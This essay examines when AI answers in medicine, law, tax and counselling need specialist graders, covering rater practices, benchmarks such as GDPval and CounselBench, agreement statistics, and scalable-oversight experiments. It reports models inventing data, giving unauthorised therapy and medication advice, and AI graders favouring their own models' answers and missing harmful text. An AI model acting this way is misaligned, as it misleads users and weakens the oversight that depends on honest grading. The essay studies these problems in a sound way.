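# When AI outputs in professional domains need specialist human review

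## How AI answers are graded, and by whom

People now ask AI models questions that they used to take to doctors, lawyers, accountants and tax advisers. Developers and researchers have the answers graded to find out how good they are and to train better models. Some graders are specialists, meaning people qualified and recently active in the field an answer is about. Others have no training in that field, and some are AI models. Specialists cost much more than the alternatives, so anyone who runs an evaluation has to decide when it needs them.

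In December 2024, for example, Google changed the rules for contractors who rated answers from Gemini, its AI assistant. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, and had been instructed to skip any prompt that required critical expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new guidance, which the news site TechCrunch had seen: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of it was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology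 question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped. One contractor asked in internal messages whether the point of skipping wasn't to give the task to someone better able to do it.

Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help Google measure how well its systems work (Android Authority, *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output*, 2024). Google also told Engadget that the new wording need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters score only what they understand.

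That is a fair answer for layout and tone, since anyone can see that a table is broken. But a lay rater has to leave the most important part of a cardiology answer unrated. The note lets Google discount the rating but does not provide a better one. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) that it had released that week. The benchmark tests whether an answer accurately reflects the material supplied with the question, so it would not catch an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated document.

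More than 200 of Google's contract raters lost their jobs in August 2025, according to Goreja (2025), citing WIRED. AI companies have since sought specialists. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, a PYMNTS article citing Bloomberg, reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. The 2024 guidance is therefore evidence of how one large developer handled a shortage of expertise at the time, but not of what Google does today.

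### What the grades are for

Developers use many of the grades given to AI answers to train their models. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold describes Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades AI answers through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers. Chiao questions a model as a patient would and as a doctor would, then looks for replies that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts grade against criteria they developed with others in their field. The developer uses the graded responses to adjust the model so that it tends to produce answers that earn good grades, a process called reinforcement learning. A grading mistake does more damage here than in an ordinary exam, because if graders keep rewarding a polished answer with an error in it, the training makes answers of that kind more common.

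Grades also determine published scores. *HealthBench Professional*, one of the tests in *InclusionMed* (2026), consists of 525 conversations with clinicians. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each case, and each model receives a single score from 0 to 100. A hospital that compares two models by this score relies on the grading behind it. Random grading errors make the comparison less precise, but a larger test averages out much of that error. Systematic errors are worse, because a grader who always prefers longer or more confident answers will favour the model that gives them, however many questions the test contains.

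Developers also use scores to decide whether a model is ready for release and for which uses. An average score can hide serious failures, since a model may answer 98 questions well and give dangerous advice on the other two.

### Three forms of grading

In the simplest arrangement, a grader sees two answers and chooses the better one. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this method in *GDPval* to grade real work products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote the tasks. For 220 of them, other members of the same occupation received the request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, to be as good as or better than the human professional's 47.6% of the time.

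Asking graders which of two unlabelled outputs they prefer suits work with no single right answer. But a preference is relative, so a memo can win even if both memos rest on a repealed statute. Removing the labels also does not fully hide who produced each output. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders may have recognised some models by habits such as OpenAI's em dashes or Grok's occasional use of its own name.

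Marking an answer correct or incorrect requires a reference answer accepted as right in advance. Multiple-choice examinations work this way. Google's Med-PaLM models reached 86.5% on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026). Writing the answer key takes expertise, but anyone, or a short program, can then do the marking. If the key is wrong or out of date, the marks based on it are wrong too. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of professional work, such as diagnosing a patient without a list of options.

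A rubric is a list of criteria for grading the answer to one question. Each criterion is worth points, and the grader marks it met or not met. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has rubrics for 2,756 medical cases taken from online communities where verified physicians reply to questions, with about six criteria per case. One criterion is that the answer identifies norovirus as the likely cause. Another deducts points if the answer wrongly suggests antibiotics for a viral infection. An AI model wrote the criteria from the physicians' replies, which were the source of the specialist knowledge, and a second AI model did the marking. In *HealthBench Professional*, physicians wrote the criteria themselves. Developers also use rubrics to train models, so a criterion the writer forgot can be missing from the model's training as well as its score.

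### Who does the grading

A generalist rater is someone paid to grade AI answers in a field they have no training in. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* found Mercor advertising for "generalists" to annotate AI search output and look for errors. The requirements included clear writing and sound reasoning. Mercor was also seeking psychiatry specialists to design clinical scenarios and check a model's output against evidence-based standards, at up to seven times the generalists' hourly rate.

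Job titles can blur this distinction. GlobalLogic employed "super raters", who usually held a master's degree or a doctorate. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that they did the same kind of work as the generalist raters. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 super raters, had spent almost a decade working in elementary schools. He would count as a specialist for an answer about teaching children to read, but as a generalist for one about heart failure. Whether a grader is a specialist depends on the question, so counting the graders' advanced degrees is not enough to establish that specialists graded the answers.

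Near-specialists fall between the two. They have trained in the broad field but not in the particular question, like a dermatologist grading an answer on heart rhythm or a tax lawyer grading an answer about another country's tax. They are easy to overlook because a form that asks only for a profession doesn't distinguish them from specialists. *GDPval* recruited more narrowly, requiring at least four years of experience in the occupation itself. Its experts had 14 years on average and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz.

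An AI grader is a language model that grades another model's answers, with or without written criteria. It can do any of the three forms of grading. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) repeats the *GDPval* comparison between AI work and a professional's work, but uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the grader instead of a specialist. Gemini receives the task, the source files, the rubric and both deliverables with their origins hidden.

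Human and AI grading are less distinct than a methods section may suggest, because some of the grades that developers record as human judgements came at least partly from a model. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by 404 Media that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Nobody outside the companies knows how common this is.

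### What a reader cannot tell from the text

A careful reader with no training can judge whether an answer addresses the question, is clear, follows the requested format, or contradicts itself. Four other properties depend on facts outside the text.

- Whether the answer meets the professional standard, meaning what a competent member of the profession would do, including what to ask, warn about, refuse or refer: advice to a parent about a child's fever can be clear and kind and still omit the question about the child's age that a doctor would have asked first.
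- Whether it reflects current evidence or law: a treatment recommendation from a guideline that a medical society replaced last spring reads exactly as it did when it was right.
- Whether it applies in the right jurisdiction, meaning the country, state, court or regulator whose rules govern the case: a deadline for bringing a claim may be correct in one American state and too late in the next.
- Whether it rests on the right calculation: a tax estimate can add up perfectly in every row and start from the wrong year's threshold.

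Tests have found models making these mistakes. Yan and colleagues found that even the best models they tested often failed to ask for missing information before giving advice. They also found that 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their training data ended than on all cases. The drops were small, all under four percentage points, and could reflect outdated knowledge or the models having seen some of the older cases in training. *GDPval* reports that every model whose failures were analysed sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

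Some of these properties can be checked without a specialist. Someone who isn't an accountant can check the estimate if they can find the official table of tax thresholds. But they need to know that the table exists and that the threshold changes each year, and the answer includes neither fact. The professional standard is harder to look up because much of it concerns what a good answer would have added.

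### Measuring agreement between graders

When no answer key exists, researchers usually judge the quality of grading by how often graders give the same verdict. Specialists in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an AI grader that OpenAI trained for the task agreed with them 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* reports that three AI graders agreed with each other in 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons, depending on the pair, but agreement among AI graders does not show that a specialist would have chosen the same winner.

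The percentage of answers on which two graders agree is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it. Two people who toss a coin for every answer will agree about half the time. McHugh, in the journal *Biochemia Medica*, reports that the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that graders are likely to agree on some cases even when they do not know the right answer. Cohen's kappa therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict, and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

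Suppose two graders each check the same 100 answers for errors:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Grader A flags | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 91 answers, the 90 that both pass and the one that both flag, so percentage agreement is 91%. But A passes 95% of everything and B passes 94%. If they handed out those verdicts at random, both would pass an answer 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% of the time and both would flag it 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of the time. Chance alone would give 89.6% agreement, and so

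kappa = (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) ≈ 0.13.

By the usual rules of thumb, that kappa indicates slight agreement. It is low because the graders agreed on only one of the ten answers that at least one of them flagged. Errors are rare in this example, so nearly all of the 91% agreement comes from answers that both graders passed. If the graders had disagreed on the same nine answers but passed 46 together and flagged 45 together, agreement would still be 91%, but kappa would be 0.82.

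Krippendorff's alpha is calculated by dividing the disagreement observed by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracting the result from 1, which gives about 0.14 for the table above. It can be used with any number of graders, even if some did not see every answer. On a scale of 1 to 5, it can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.80 before they rely on the grades.

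For numerical scores, many studies report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* cites an example from *MedHELM*, a collection of 121 kinds of medical task. A jury of AI models reached 0.47 against clinicians' ratings, and clinicians reached 0.43 against one another. The jury agreed with clinicians about as much as clinicians agreed with one another, but both figures are low.

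Macro F1 is common where graders mark rubric criteria as met or not met. For "met", F1 combines the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the AI grader matched with the share of the AI grader's "met" verdicts that the physician matched, and it is high only if both shares are high. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. In *LiveMedBench*, two physicians scored 0.89 against each other, and the AI grader scored 0.76 against the physicians. The two graders in the table would score about 0.57.

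The same verdicts can show strong or weak agreement depending on the statistic used. Yan and colleagues asked the two physicians whether 292 of the machine-written criteria were accurate and relevant. One approved 96% of them and the other 91%. The published agreement is 0.89 on Gwet's AC1, which allows for much less chance agreement than Cohen's kappa when one verdict dominates. Those figures imply that the physicians gave the same verdict on about 90% of the criteria and that kappa would have been only about 0.2. AC1 is high because both physicians approved most of the criteria, while kappa is low because they seldom objected to the same one.

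No agreement statistic measures whether the graders are right. For that, someone has to establish which answers were wrong, then work out what share of them each grader caught (sensitivity) and what share of the correct answers each grader passed (specificity). If the ten answers flagged in the table were the only wrong ones, grader A caught five of them and grader B caught six. If five of the 90 answers both graders passed were also wrong, agreement is still 91% and kappa is still 0.13, but A caught only a third of the errors and B 40%. Two graders with the same gaps in their training are likely to miss some of the same errors, and each error they both miss counts as an agreement.

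## The case for requiring a qualified specialist

Measuring how many errors a grader catches requires first knowing which answers are wrong. People who want specialists to grade professional answers argue that only specialists can reliably identify the wrong ones, because many of the worst errors are omissions.

Suppose a user who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks an AI model what to take for a sore knee, and the model recommends ibuprofen at the dose printed on the packet. The dose is correct, but the advice is dangerous because ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a toxic level. A pharmacist would have warned about the interaction before mentioning a dose. A careful reader without training could confirm the dose, but would look up the interaction only if they already suspected one.

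Much of the professional standard consists of habits that people learn in training and supervised practice. A competent lawyer asks when an accident happened before discussing whether the claim is a good one, because the deadline for suing may have passed. An auditor refuses to sign accounts without seeing the records behind them. An answer that ignores these habits can still read well.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI answers about the scientists' own papers. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it to use. The specialist called it accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, from which the engineers had learned most about improving the array. A model developer analysing the same answer also noted that crucial information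 was missing, but only the specialist saw that the answer had the sequence of tests wrong.

Specialists miss errors too, which is a reason to give them a checklist. Work with specialists on 68 questions and answers produced a structured list of 20 error patterns. Ten other scientists found problems of correctness and completeness without the list, but it appeared to help them notice invented details and citation errors they had overlooked.

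### Services that buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets for repairs and medical care. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the idea of credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast these with clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking. A car repair is a credence good because the owner can tell whether the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part.

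The seller can exploit this in several ways. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes undertreatment, where the customer gets less than the problem requires, from overtreatment, where the customer gets an expensive service when a cheap one would do. A seller can also overcharge by doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates Darby and Karni's argument that, even in a competitive market, sellers tend to prescribe more than is necessary when they know more than the customer about what the customer needs and it is cheaper for one firm to both diagnose the problem and fix it.

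Buyers who know more seem to fare better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in health or in their attitude to surgery, so the study doesn't prove that the extra operations were unnecessary. A field experiment in Athens, which Chiu and Karni also cite, found that taxi drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route.

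Professional advice from an AI model is also a credence good, and a lay rater is in a worse position than the car owner, who at least learns whether the car starts. The rater sees only the text and never learns what happened to the person who followed it. The prediction of overtreatment does not directly apply, because a model earns nothing from unnecessary treatment. But training on lay grades can reward advice that only looks adequate, even if nobody intends fraud.

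Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention some remedies that markets for credence goods have produced, such as warranties, published standard times for common repairs, and rules that keep doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. In their model, sellers have reason to be honest if customers can verify which service they received, or if a liability rule protects them from getting too little. The model also assumes that customers are alike and that it isn't worthwhile to go elsewhere once a seller has made a diagnosis. A specialist grader is a comparable remedy because they can tell what the user needed and earn nothing from the answer. A good reference, like the published repair times, can sometimes do part of the same job.

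### Choosing between experts without being one

A grader who cannot judge an answer might still judge its source. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. In Goldman's account, an expert has a large store of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. The novice cannot check many of an expert's statements, which Goldman calls esoteric, and struggles to tell how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Goldman suggests five other things to go by: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Each of these is a weaker guide when the apparent expert is a language model.

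If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, Goldman says a novice may infer that the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A language model can reply at once and in good prose on almost any subject, so its fluency is little evidence that it knows the subject at hand.

A grader who checks every reference in an answer can still misjudge its quality. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three models write 189 answers to essay questions from the exam. A law graduate then checked every law and precedent they mentioned. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false, as were 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws. OpenAI's o3 had a higher share of false references than the company's older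 GPT-4o under every style of prompt. Yet members of a law faculty gave o3 average scores of about 30 out of 100 and GPT-4o about 17, so ranking the two models by the accuracy of their references would have reversed the faculty's order.

Agreement between sources can also be worth less than it seems. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose sources X and Y both assert a claim. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

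[P(X asserts it | true) / P(X asserts it | false)] × [P(Y asserts it | X does, true) / P(Y asserts it | X does, false)].

The first ratio measures the evidence from X's assertion alone, and the second measures what Y's agreement adds. If X asserts the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, X's assertion turns even odds into 4 to 1. If Y is equally reliable and independent of X, its agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1. But if Y repeats X 90% of the time whether or not X is right, the second ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Two language models trained on much of the same text probably fall somewhere in between, and a lay grader cannot tell where.

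Credentials help because they show that other experts have tested someone. A model's closest equivalent is a benchmark score, which is only as reliable as the grading or answer key behind it. Anyone who cites a high score as a reason not to use specialists is relying either on the specialists who worked on the benchmark or on a score that may be wrong.

Knowing who funded two conflicting studies can also help a novice choose between them. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice grader cannot use differences in interests to choose between two answers from the same model, or between answers in a blinded comparison, where the grader does not know whose model wrote each one.

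Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of all. Few people today can check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. People often never get such a chance to check professional advice. The tax authority may never audit a return with a mistaken deduction, and a patient may recover despite poor advice. A good record in one subject may also be weak evidence of ability in another. With no sample answers to imitate, o3 averaged 51.3 in constitutional law and 10.7 in civil law, though Choi and colleagues used a different grader for each subject, so stricter grading may explain some of the gap.

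The same five cues are much more useful for choosing graders. A manager with no medical training may not know which of two answers about heart failure is right, but can confirm that a cardiologist is licensed, still sees patients and has no stake in the model, and can find out how well the cardiologist has graded before. Goldman adds that once a few experts have proved themselves, a novice can rely on them to appraise others.

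### When a court needs an expert witness

Jurors in American malpractice trials decide whether a professional did a bad job, but they are untrained and usually can't rely on their own sense of what a competent doctor or lawyer would have done. The person suing has to call an expert to explain the professional standard and how the defendant fell short of it, unless the fault is within common knowledge.

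New Jersey requires most people who sue a professional for malpractice to supply an affidavit of merit, a sworn statement from a suitably licensed person that the work probably fell below professional standards. In *Hubbard v. Reed* (2001), a dentist had allegedly pulled the wrong tooth. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the patient needed no affidavit, because jurors could recognise that mistake without help. In *Cowley v. Virtua Health System* (2020), by contrast, a hospital patient's stomach tube came out and the staff did not put it back, but the records indicated that the patient had refused to have it reinserted. The court held that jurors would need an expert to tell them what staff should do when a patient refuses treatment that a doctor has ordered.

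These cases suggest that a specialist is needed when someone who knew all the facts still couldn't recognise the fault without knowing how the profession works. If a user asks for a letter disputing their 2024 tax bill and the model disputes the 2023 bill, any grader who reads the request can fail the answer. The ibuprofen answer needs a specialist because even a grader who read the conversation several times would have to know about lithium to see the fault.

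The common-knowledge exception in malpractice law lets jurors find an obvious fault without expert testimony, but it doesn't let them certify that the treatment was good. If they see no obvious mistake and no expert testifies, the claim fails because the plaintiff hasn't proved it. A lay grader who passes every AI answer without an obvious mistake is concluding that the answers are good because they saw nothing wrong with them.

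Courts also restrict which experts may testify. New Jersey generally requires a witness who testifies against a medical specialist to practise the same specialty, which would exclude many near-specialists. Judges face the novice's problem of assessing experts when they decide whether to admit scientific testimony. Goldman recounts that from 1923 to 1993 the governing test was whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision then made general acceptance one of several criteria, along with peer review. Under either test, a judge who cannot assess a method relies partly on what other experts think of it.

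### Duties of people who review AI output

Rules on the professional use of AI also call for a competent person to check the output. The American Bar Association applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and they remain responsible for the work. How much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has tested a contract-summarising tool on a sample may not need to reread every contract. The opinion is guidance, and lawyers are bound by the rules their state has adopted.

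California is stricter about some medical decisions. Under SB 1120, a state law that took effect in January 2025, health insurers can use AI to review treatment requests. But only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case can refuse a request as medically unnecessary. For example, a dermatologist's licence alone would not qualify someone to refuse a request for heart surgery.

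Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require those people to have a professional qualification. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this requirement to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027.

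These rules apply to people who use AI in their work for clients, patients and the public. They do not cover who must grade answers for a developer's training or benchmarks, so they support specialist grading only by analogy. The analogy has some force, since one grader's mistakes can affect a model that advises far more people than any lawyer does. But the ABA's contract example suggests that specialists could check a sample and leave the rest to other methods.

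### GDPval in practice

Patwardhan and colleagues put considerable effort into having specialists grade AI work in *GDPval*, which covers 44 occupations across nine sectors of the American economy. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. The 220 graded tasks are public and come from a full set of 1,320. OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of the professionals who applied to write tasks. Each task went through an average of five human reviews. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements, and people from the occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it.

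The grading took even more work. OpenAI ran each model three times on each public task and had three specialists compare each result with a professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At just over an hour each, they would take one person about a working year. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they judged a task, and that time would cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation.

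It often takes someone who knows the job to tell a slightly weaker report from a dangerous one, and a win rate counts both as losses. When other professionals from the same occupations reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% were "catastrophic", a label for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. The reasons the models lost are weaker evidence for requiring specialists, because a generalist could have caught many of the faults for much less money. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions.

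*GDPval* reports 71% agreement among specialists and 66% between specialists and OpenAI's automated grader, with half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The gap is small, but the automated grader matched specialists less well on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. The grader was based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader could not grade them reliably, and they do not consider it a full substitute for specialists.

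Even specialist graders can only judge the abilities a task tests. *GDPval* gives models the full context in a single request, so it provides little evidence of whether a model would ask a client the right questions. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

### What specialists saw in legal and counselling answers

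The Japanese bar exam study shows that visible and less visible faults don't always occur together. Choi and colleagues had seven members of a law faculty, one for each compulsory subject, grade essays by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, close to the 25 below which a candidate fails outright, and no answer earned the top grade. Newer models have long since overtaken these three, so the graders' comments are now more useful than the scores.

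The graders left comments on 104 answers. When the models received only the question, 10 of 36 comments complained about format, such as fragments in bullet points. When the models also received sample answers to imitate, that fell to 2 of 32. Complaints that the answer applied the law poorly to the facts hardly changed, from 13 of 36 to 10 of 32. The samples mostly fixed the format problems, which anyone could see, but did little to improve the legal analysis that lawyers cared about. The numbers are small, and each subject had only one grader. Still, training on lay grades could plausibly also improve format while doing little for the legal analysis.

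Counselling is a harder test of the case for specialists, because many people feel able to judge whether a reply is kind and helpful. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous users. For each question, it collected replies from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the therapist's reply that had the most votes. One hundred mental health professionals rated the replies without knowing the source of any reply or that AI had written some of them. Five professionals rated each reply, for 2,000 evaluations in total, and their ratings were fairly consistent.

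One criterion was whether a reply gave therapeutic or diagnostic guidance that only a licensed professional should give. The graders flagged 14% of Llama's replies for this, although Llama had the highest overall rating. GPT-4 occasionally recommended specific types of medication, such as SSRIs, a class of antidepressants. All three models sometimes suggested techniques such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy. The professionals objected that such techniques need tailoring to the patient and oversight by someone trained, though a lay reader may see them as the most useful part of the reply.

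Li and colleagues also gave the replies and criteria to nine AI graders. Most scored the replies higher than the professionals had, often giving perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual accuracy. All nine gave every reply the lowest possible toxicity rating, even where professionals had flagged harmful or inappropriate language. Most caught none of the incorrect or toxic sentences that at least two professionals had marked.

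Ten of the professionals then wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular failures, and five others judged the replies of nine models. GPT-5 suggested specific therapy techniques in 85% of its replies to the questions meant to elicit them, compared with 20% for GPT-4. For medication, the figures were 47% and 0%. There were only about 20 questions for each type of failure, but GPT-5 was clearly worse than GPT-4 by this standard. The best AI grader reached an F1 score of only 0.50 at detecting the failures, even when given a definition and an example of each.

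### Does a licence protect the public or the profession?

A sceptic can reply that "qualified" tends to mean "licensed", and that licences protect the people who hold them. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing let doctors restrict entry to their profession. Professionals who grade AI answers may have a similar interest, since each answer they fail is a reason to keep paying professionals. Goldman warns that novices have particular trouble detecting a bias shared by a whole field, and cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had far more credentials than demonstrated expertise.

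The counselling study offers some evidence that the professionals grading the replies did not simply favour their colleagues. They gave the therapists' replies 2.60 out of 5 overall, below all three models, and gave Llama's 4.29. They also flagged the therapists more often than any model for unauthorised medical advice, in 17% of cases. The graders did not know whose work they were reading, which removed the most direct way to favour their own side. The therapists had written short, informal posts for a forum, so we can infer little from these results about their work with patients.

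Hiding an answer's source from reviewers doesn't remove a bias built into the standard they apply. Li and colleagues define unauthorised medical advice partly by who should be allowed to give it. A rule against suggesting mindfulness without an assessment might protect vulnerable patients, or it might mainly protect therapists' business. A specialist can judge whether an answer broke the rule, but to learn whether the rule helps patients, researchers would have to compare outcomes for people who do and don't get such advice. Patients' views should also count in setting the standard.

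An evaluation can also require competence without requiring a licence. Many of the occupations in *GDPval* don't require one, and OpenAI selected people by experience, an interview and a quiz. A more direct method would be to test applicants on a set of answers, some with known errors, and hire those who catch the errors and accept the sound answers, whatever their credentials. Someone who knows the field would still have to prepare the test.

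## The case for generalist raters with references and AI help

If finding known errors is a better test of a grader than holding a licence, some people with no professional background might pass it. Supporters of generalist raters think many would, given some training, good references and an AI model to help them look for mistakes.

Generalists are also much easier to find. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people through Prolific, each for an hour or two of work, for one round of a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Finding that many cardiologists would take much longer. With so many raters, a developer can have several people grade the same answer, compare their verdicts and stop using those who do badly.

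Generalists are the right judges for some questions. Most people who ask a model about a rash are not dermatologists. A lay rater can tell whether the reply makes sense to them and whether they would know what to do next, while a dermatologist may not notice an unexplained term because they use it every day.

In the lithium example, a lay rater would not think to look up the interaction with ibuprofen, but supporters of this view can answer that an AI model can write a critique that points it out. The rater can then confirm the interaction in an official drug reference within a few minutes. Although noticing an omission takes training, a careful untrained rater with a good source may be able to check one that somebody has pointed out.

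### Averaging many raters

Early evidence for untrained raters came from simple language tasks. In 2008, Rion Snow and colleagues found that the averaged labels of several online workers could match experts' labels on tasks such as judging the emotion in a headline.

Averaging helps when raters make different mistakes. Suppose each rater is right about 75% of answers and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least three out of five are right about a given answer is

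10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90.

Jain and colleagues found a smaller gain. Their raters searched the web to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies was accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been unrelated, the vote would have been right about 90% of the time, so many raters were probably wrong about the same sentences.

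Majority voting lowers accuracy when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of five raters has a 40% chance of noticing that ibuprofen is dangerous with lithium, a majority will notice only 32% of the time. The developer could instead send an answer for further review whenever any of the five objects, which would catch this error 92% of the time. But if each rater also objects to 10% of sound answers, 41% of sound answers would also go to review.

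Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who studies automatically generated text, took part in a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which the results from lay people and experts did not differ much. But in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (2023), he argues that lay grading suits modern language models less well, citing a study by Zixiu Wu, Simone Balloccu and colleagues. In it, therapists and lay people rated "reflections", the sentences in which a therapist restates what a client has just said. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.74 for reflections by GPT-2 and 0.44 for those by the more capable GPT-3. Reiter suggests that GPT-3's faults were subtler, or that its fluency misled the lay raters. Part of the drop could also be statistical, because if fewer reflections are obviously bad, the two groups have fewer easy cases to agree on.

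Wu, Balloccu and colleagues also mixed in reflections written by real therapists. Both groups rated these lower among GPT-3's reflections than among GPT-2's, and the effect was considerably stronger for lay people. One lay rater called the same sentence coherent in one experiment and incoherent in the other. Adding more raters would not correct this, because the surrounding texts shift raters' scores in the same direction.

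### Testing generalists who have AI help

AI safety researchers study assisted graders because they expect models to outperform even specialists at some tasks, leaving nobody who can check the work unaided, a problem they call scalable oversight. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed studying it while specialists can still provide the right answers, using a method now known as sandwiching. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the roles, a non-expert supervises a model that is capable of the task but may not do what the person wants, and an expert can reliably evaluate the output. Researchers give the non-expert help and measure how close the result comes to what expert supervision achieves.

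The assisted person should also do better than the model does alone. Otherwise, the developer could drop the person and accept the model's verdicts. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to write critiques, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

In a more encouraging early sandwiching experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either unaided people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That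 strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

Web access does not make up for missing training on hard questions either. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, skilled non-specialists with web access got 34% right, compared with 65% for specialists and 25% for guessing. These scores measure answering rather than grading. Someone who cannot solve a chemistry problem may still find a mistake in a worked solution, but they may also believe a wrong solution they would never have thought of.

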